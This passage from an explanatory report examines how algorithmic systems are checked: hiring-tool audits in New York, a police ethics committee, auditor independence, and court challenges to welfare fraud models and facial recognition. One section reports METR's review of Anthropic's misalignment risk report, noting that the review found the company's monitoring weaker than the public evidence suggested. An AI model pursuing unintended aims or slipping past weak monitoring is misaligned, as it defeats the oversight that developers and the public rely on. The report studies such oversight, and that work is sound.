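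A complaints office would make it easier for people to be heard, but it wouldn't tell a rejected applicant that software was involved. The department could learn more by using its legal powers to ask 100 randomly chosen large employers what software their recruiters use. If 60 used covered tools and 10 of those had published audits, the city would have its first real estimate of the compliance rate.

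### A police force asks an ethics committee

Outsiders can review projects as well as measure systems. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham in England, has put its data projects before an ethics committee since 2019. The force set up the committee with the region's elected police and crime commissioner. The committee's members are outsiders with backgrounds in areas such as law, computer science and community work, and its first chair was the legal scholar Marion Oswald.

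The force's data analysts bring a proposal to a meeting of the committee, which can support it, ask for changes or more information, or advise against it, but the chief constable makes the decision. The committee can ask questions that a New York bias auditor never does, such as what the tool is for, whether it would help and what officers would do with a name on a list. Its papers and minutes are public.

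In 2020 WIRED reported on the committee's best-known case, a government-funded project led by the force to predict who would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75%, but then found a coding error, and the corrected figures for the West Midlands were below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support continuing the project in that form, and the project ended.

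The committee was clearly right, but the developers found the error. If the developers had missed it, the committee would have weighed the project's benefits using a figure about four times too high, and nothing in its papers would have revealed the mistake. A panel like this judges reasoning well but depends on other people for the facts.

One case can't show how often the force follows the committee's advice, and neither body seems to publish a count. A list of each recommendation, the force's reply and what the tool was doing a year later would be more useful than a count, and the minutes already record many of the recommendations.

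The committee also sees only what the force brings to it, and an officer can use a chatbot without first writing a project proposal. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that a police intelligence report included a football match that never took place, and that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. The force had relied on that report when it argued for keeping an Israeli club's fans away from a game in Birmingham.

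### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report, which had concluded that the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

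This is a more useful answer than a pass or a fail. A company could truthfully announce that an independent reviewer had agreed with its conclusion, but the reason for agreeing offers little reassurance about the next model. If the risk is low because the model's ability is low, the finding will no longer hold as ability grows. The review came out three months after the date the assessment describes, which is a long time in this field.

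METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could publish that opinion but not the examples, so other experts can't check its reading, and Anthropic can't easily defend itself in public without releasing the examples. There may be good security reasons for the secrecy, but readers have to trust one organisation's judgement. Still, an unflattering sentence in a review the company cooperated with is fairly strong evidence that the company didn't write it.

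METR examined whether the risk was as low as Anthropic said. It was not asked to weigh benefits, and did not. Anthropic kept the decision about what benefits would justify that level of risk.

### Four tests of independence

A reviewer's independence depends on who pays it, who picks it, who controls what it can see, and what happens when it finds a problem. These matter more than whether it is a separate organisation, which is the test people often use.

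| | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Who grants access | What a bad finding does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias auditor | The employer or the developer | The same | The same | Nothing under the hiring law, apart from publication |
| West Midlands committee | The bodies that set it up | The same | The force | The chief constable considers it |
| METR's review | METR's own funders | Anthropic has to agree | Anthropic | Anthropic considers it |
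| State Comptroller | Taxpayers | Voters | State law | The city has to answer, but can decline the advice |

METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure, but a company may deny access to an evaluator that published a harsh review, and without access METR has little to evaluate.

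The Comptroller does best on the first three tests. Employers couldn't choose a more lenient comptroller, and the department couldn't end the audit by refusing to cooperate. None of the parties had hired the Comptroller, which helps explain why the Comptroller's audit produced the harshest finding about Local Law 144. Canadian departments pick their own peer reviewers and European developers pick their own notified bodies, so both would look more like the top row.

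None of the four can stop a system from being used, which isn't always a flaw. METR would probably get less access if it had a veto, and a volunteer committee would need lawyers. But a reviewer without a veto needs some other way to give a bad finding consequences, and EU law on large online platforms has a good one. When a platform's annual independent audit finds faults, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The European Commission receives the audit and the platform's response, and can fine the company. New York could require a similar response to any impact ratio below 0.8 without banning any tools.

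### Auditors the client doesn't choose

Pollution audits provide good evidence that letting companies choose their own auditors corrupts the results. *Null Compliance* cites an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants. Those plants got an auditor at random, a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of the measurements.

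Under the old rules, auditors repeatedly reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new rules, which included random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks, they were 80% less likely to report a reading over the limit as under it, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show which had the largest effect. It does show that auditors in the same place reported much more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer hired them.

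Re-checking a hiring audit would be harder than re-checking a chimney, because the second auditor would need the applicants' data. But the cost wouldn't be prohibitive. If 2,000 employers needed audits and a re-check cost $15,000, re-checking 5% of them would cost $1.5 million a year, or $750 for each of the 2,000. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies was in effect a re-check, and it suggests the city would find plenty of problems.

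A city can also employ the auditors itself, as New York plans to do for its agencies' AI tools through the GUARD Act's new office. The office will also investigate complaints and list the systems it has assessed before use, according to the New York City Council (2025). Employing public staff settles who pays the auditors and who chooses them, but it doesn't by itself give them access to the systems. In August, City & State (2026) reported that a follow-up by the Comptroller, separate from the hiring audit, found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, and the office can't audit tools it doesn't know about. The office also has no role in private hiring.

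For private AI systems, most proposals would have the government accredit auditors and leave companies to hire them. The United States did roughly this for company accounts after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress created a board that registers accounting firms, inspects their work and can punish them, though companies still pay their own auditors.

*New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported in September that a package of New York council bills would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) gives the US Chamber of Commerce's objections, including that several of the bills demand compliance with standards that don't exist yet. The Chamber opposes much of the package, but it has a point here, because accreditation means checking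 that auditors apply a standard properly. With hiring tools, the city had to invent the auditing method and the market for auditors at the same time.

Virginia legislators appear to have been considering "independent verification organizations", based on the 2026 bills in Steptoe's (2026) tracker of state legislation. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have developed the general idea under the name "regulatory markets". The government licenses private bodies to check AI developers and sets the results those bodies must achieve, and developers choose among them. In some versions, a developer that passes gets some protection if it is sued.

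Private verifiers could hire specialists faster than a government can and update their tests every month. But they would compete for customers, which would recreate the Gujarat problem unless the government re-checks their work and revokes licences. Because certification would protect developers from lawsuits, a lenient certificate would also weaken the applicant's position in court. Someone has to set the results that verifiers enforce. If the government specifies how much harm is acceptable and for what benefit, elected officials have made the judgment and the verifiers only apply it. If it asks for something vague, such as "reasonable safety", verifiers chosen by developers will make that judgment.

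## Courts review the judgment afterwards

The auditors and panels in the previous section cannot stop a system that fails their checks, but a court can, because a government department that loses a case has to obey the ruling. Judges act only when somebody sues, usually after the system has been running for some time. They also answer a narrower question than whether the system's benefits outweigh its social costs.

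Suppose a welfare office investigates an honest applicant because its fraud model flagged them. The applicant can challenge the model only if they find out that it exists and have standing, a close enough connection to the decision for the law to let them sue. The judge may ask whether the office had the legal power to use the model and followed the required procedure, whether its reasons make sense, and whether any interference with the applicant's rights was proportionate. The judge won't ask whether the money should have been spent on debt advice instead. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), a High Court ruling on police facial recognition, two English judges wrote that their role did not include "making political, social or economic choices".

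Proportionality brings judges closest to the judgment itself, since it makes them compare a system's purpose with its effect on people's rights.

### A fraud system nobody could check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Agencies pooled records, such as those on work, housing and debts, about people in a chosen area, and a risk model flagged people for investigation. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, pilots ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. Parliament created one in 2014 without meaningful debate, and several legislators later struggled to remember their part in it.

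Two individuals and five organisations, including a lawyers' human rights committee and two privacy foundations, brought the case, according to the Hague District Court's *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020). They challenged the legislation itself, so they didn't need to find a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged.

The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that detecting fraud was a pressing social need. In February 2020 it ruled that the legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the legislation failed to strike a "fair balance" between that need and the intrusion into private life.

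Secrecy badly weakened the government's case. The government wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The law also didn't require officials to tell people that SyRI had assessed them, so someone with a wrong risk report had little chance to contest it. The judges couldn't check how the model worked either. They saw a risk of discrimination because the government had used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, and without that information they couldn't tell whether the safeguards dealt with it. Nazir, in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, a summary for a civil liberties group, gives both the lack of transparency and the risk of stigmatising these districts as grounds for the ruling.

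The court in effect put the burden of proof on the government. SyRI's operators had most of the evidence about its costs, and the court held their refusal to share it against them.

The court weighed the benefits less strictly. In its statement, translated by The Next Web (2020), it compared the intrusion with the legislation's objectives and did not mention results. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had not yet exposed any fraudsters. A stricter court could have asked how much fraud the system was finding before giving the aim so much weight.

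The ruling left the law without binding force (Dommering, 2020, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*), and the government didn't appeal. But the judges had rejected the legislation only "in its current form", so a new law with an open model and independent checks might have survived review. Amsterdam carried on designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, and in December 2020 the lower house of parliament passed a bill on data sharing between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

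### Half a million faces and one claimant

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras at public events scanned passing faces, and software compared them with a watchlist. The force used the system about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said he had walked past the cameras in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018.

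The force couldn't confirm Bridges's account, because the software immediately deletes the data of anyone it doesn't match, but accepted it "for pragmatic reasons". A less cooperative force might have argued that Bridges had no proof, even though a privacy safeguard was the reason he had none.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, Bridges lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

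The first was that the force's policies left too much to individual officers. They could add people to a watchlist simply because they wanted intelligence on them, and no rule limited where they could put the cameras. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires.

The second concerned the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the force had a statutory duty to write. The judges rejected some criticisms of it, since it did explain the system and mention Article 8. It failed because it wrongly assumed that the force could use the cameras lawfully, and so proposed nothing to fix the excessive discretion. This was a legal mistake, and a force with clear rules might have won with much the same document.

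The third was that the force had never properly checked the software for racial or sexual bias. One of its officers had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and seen no sign of bias. The judges pointed out that the officer didn't know who had walked past without setting off an alert. Women accounted for 84 of the 208 false alerts, or about 40%. The software therefore wrongly flagged women less often than men if half the passers-by were women, but about twice as often if only a quarter were. The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but said it didn't relieve the police of their duty to check. They also rejected the argument that human review of each match was enough, because people misidentify faces too.

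### Is the burden a matter of multiplication?

Bridges also argued that the two uses of the cameras had been disproportionate. The Court of Appeal had already found both uses unlawful, so it didn't need to decide this, but it did and sided with the police.

The parties disagreed about the last stage of the test, whether the police had struck a fair balance between the individual and the community. The benefits were two arrests in the shopping street and, at the exhibition, the recognition of a woman who had made a false bomb report there the year before. The cost to Bridges was that the software had processed his face, though it deleted the data almost instantly and no officer spoke to him. Bridges's lawyers argued that the court should count everyone whose face the cameras had scanned.

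The judges answered that Bridges had complained only about the effect on himself and had challenged two particular uses. They said it might well be right to weigh the effect on everyone if somebody challenged a general policy or a law. But they also held that a negligible burden on each person doesn't become heavy because many people bear it, since this was "not a question of simple multiplication".

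If one scan causes a loss of privacy worth 5p, an invented figure, then two scans cost Bridges 10p and 500,000 scans cost the public £25,000. A net benefit test would weigh the £25,000 against the value of the arrests, but the court weighed something like the 10p against that value.

Refusing to add up small burdens is defensible, because rights protect individuals and a total can be large even when nobody suffers much. Most people wouldn't let a murderer go free to spare a million strangers a moment's irritation, however much irritation that added up to.

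But the court's method counts the benefit to the public as a whole and the burden one person at a time. If the police scan ten times as many faces and make ten times as many arrests, the benefit grows and the burden stays the same, so the balance improves as the system expands. The method also works badly when a few people bear most of the harm. Nearly everyone who passes a camera loses privacy for a fraction of a second, but a few are stopped in the street because of a false match, and judging the system by its effect on a typical passer-by leaves them out. Counting the burden this way also misses effects that don't fall on any one person, such as a protest attracting half the crowd it would otherwise have had.

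The decision didn't depend on these remarks, so they don't strictly bind later courts. The judges had also left room to count everyone when the challenge is to a policy, as it was in the next big case.

### The Metropolitan Police win in 2026

On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a watchlist photo of his brother. The officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued that May. Carlo had been avoiding protests where the police might use the cameras.

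The Metropolitan Police, or Met, responded by promising to review its policy thoroughly and admitting that parts of it weren't clearly worded. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, the lawsuit led the Met to drop broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and "associates" from its new policy of September 2024. The lawsuit probably helped, but according to the judgment, the Met had decided on a review in March, two months before the claim. The Met also paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy, so no judge ruled on whether the policy behind Thompson's stop was lawful.

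The claimants then challenged the new policy on one point, arguing that it still left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where. The High Court disagreed in April 2026. The policy allows three uses: in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, and to find a particular person based on specific intelligence. It defines who can go on a watchlist and requires a proportionality assessment each time.

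The claimants' expert calculated that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85% of the Met's area, or 62% on a later estimate. The judges refused to admit the calculation because a rule can cover most of a city and still be clear. That is sound law, but whether the rules are clear is a very different question from the one Londoners might care about, which is whether cameras in most of the city would be worth it.

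The claimants had expressly not raised proportionality. Page's *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) lists questions the narrow claim left open, including whether the policy was necessary, whether the police would choose locations in a racially discriminatory way, and whether the policy could cover permanent cameras. The judges called the last point "speculation". Two months later, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the Met would put cameras on street furniture in the West End by the end of the year. In a six-month trial of this method in Croydon, 470,000 people had passed the cameras and the police had made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people.

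The Met's error rate is low, with one false alert for every 33,435 faces scanned in roughly the first eight months of 2024. But Big Brother Watch estimates that 4.2 million faces were scanned in 2025, which would mean about 126 false alerts at the same rate. The Met has since made its matching stricter, so the real figure may be lower. A court that followed the Bridges reasoning could call the burden on the people scanned negligible, but it would still have to consider those who, like Thompson, spent part of the day convincing the police that they had been misidentified.

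No English court has decided whether the Met's policy as a whole is proportionate. Page notes that supporters of the technology are nonetheless using the ruling to argue for wider use. Thompson intends to appeal.

### Visa refusals in Canada

Someone refused a Canadian visa can ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision. If a judge agrees to hear the case, the judge usually considers mainly whether the officer's decision was reasonable, meaning that the reasons make sense given the evidence and the law. An applicant who wins gets a new decision from another officer, who may refuse again.

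Several applicants have argued that officers relied unfairly on Chinook, the tool that summarises visa files. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), Justice Henry Brown accepted that software had helped to assemble the information but found that an officer had made the decision. He said that whether the decision was upheld depended on whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of artificial intelligence, because to hold otherwise would put process above substance. The English Court of Appeal took almost the opposite view in *Bridges*, saying that good processes tend to produce better decisions and make public bodies accountable.

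The Canadian approach still addresses some of the harm. If a tool leads officers to give everyone the same vague reasons, a judge can set aside a refusal for its poor reasons without examining the tool. The court fairly often sets aside thinly reasoned refusals. But the approach doesn't cover the sorting that comes before a decision. An applicant whom the triage software has put in a slow queue has no refusal to challenge, and can at most ask a judge to order a decision after an unreasonable delay.

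In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), two Somali women had lost their refugee status after officials matched their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The women suspected that the border agency had used facial recognition software, but the agency refused to disclose its method. The Federal Court set aside the refugee tribunal's decision, partly because the tribunal had accepted this secrecy too readily.

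No reported case appears to have been decided on the ground that an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) was missing or poor. One reason is that a Treasury Board directive requires the AIA, and Canadian courts have usually treated such directives as internal management rules that outsiders can't enforce. Statutes require both the DPIA in *Bridges* and the environmental statement in the United States, so judges can act when an authority gets them wrong. If Parliament wrote the AIA into law, a refused applicant could at least argue that the department had skipped it.

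### Delay, cost and who gets to sue

| Case | Claim began | Latest ruling | What the claimants got |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2018 | February 2020 | Legislation without binding force |
| Bridges | October 2018 | August 2020 | A declaration that the police had broken the law |
| Thompson and Carlo | May 2024 | April 2026 | A settlement for Thompson, then defeat in court |

Each claim took about two years, and the London cameras kept running throughout. In 2025, 4.2 million faces passed them, all while the Met's policy was before the court. Two years isn't long for litigation, and it gave the judges time to examine the evidence closely. But a welfare office can make tens of thousands of decisions in that time, and most of the people affected won't seek a correction.

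Suing is expensive too. In England the losing side normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. Thompson and Carlo could take the risk because Big Brother Watch had promised to cover them. They asked the High Court to limit their liability to the money raised for the case, but in September 2025 the judge expected the group to add a sum from its own reserves. 11KBW (2025), the barristers' chambers that acted for the Met, reports that the judge also considered how the police's legal spending affects other policing. A rule that protects police budgets by exposing campaigners to costs will mean fewer challenges, although the public does pay for both the cameras and their defence. Someone whose only complaint is a wrongful stop would rarely sue without the support of a group like Big Brother Watch.

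Remedies vary in strength. Bridges had also asked for damages, but the parties agreed that a declaration was enough. The Court of Appeal ordered each side to pay its own costs, so the police faced no financial penalty beyond their legal bill. The ruling left them free to write clearer rules and start again, which they later did. The Hague court's ruling was much stronger because officials could no longer rely on the legislation.

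Courts are unusually hard for either side to capture. Neither party picks or pays the judge, both argue in public, and a higher court can correct the judge's reasoning, as one did in Bridges's favor. Pollution auditors in Gujarat began reporting more truthfully under similar conditions.

The parties can still influence what a judge decides. Campaign groups pick the cases they can afford and the arguments they think will win, which is probably why nobody tested the proportionality of the Met's policy. A public body with a weak case can settle it and rewrite the rule, as the Met did. That helped Thompson and perhaps Londoners, but it left people stopped under similar policies elsewhere without a ruling to rely on.
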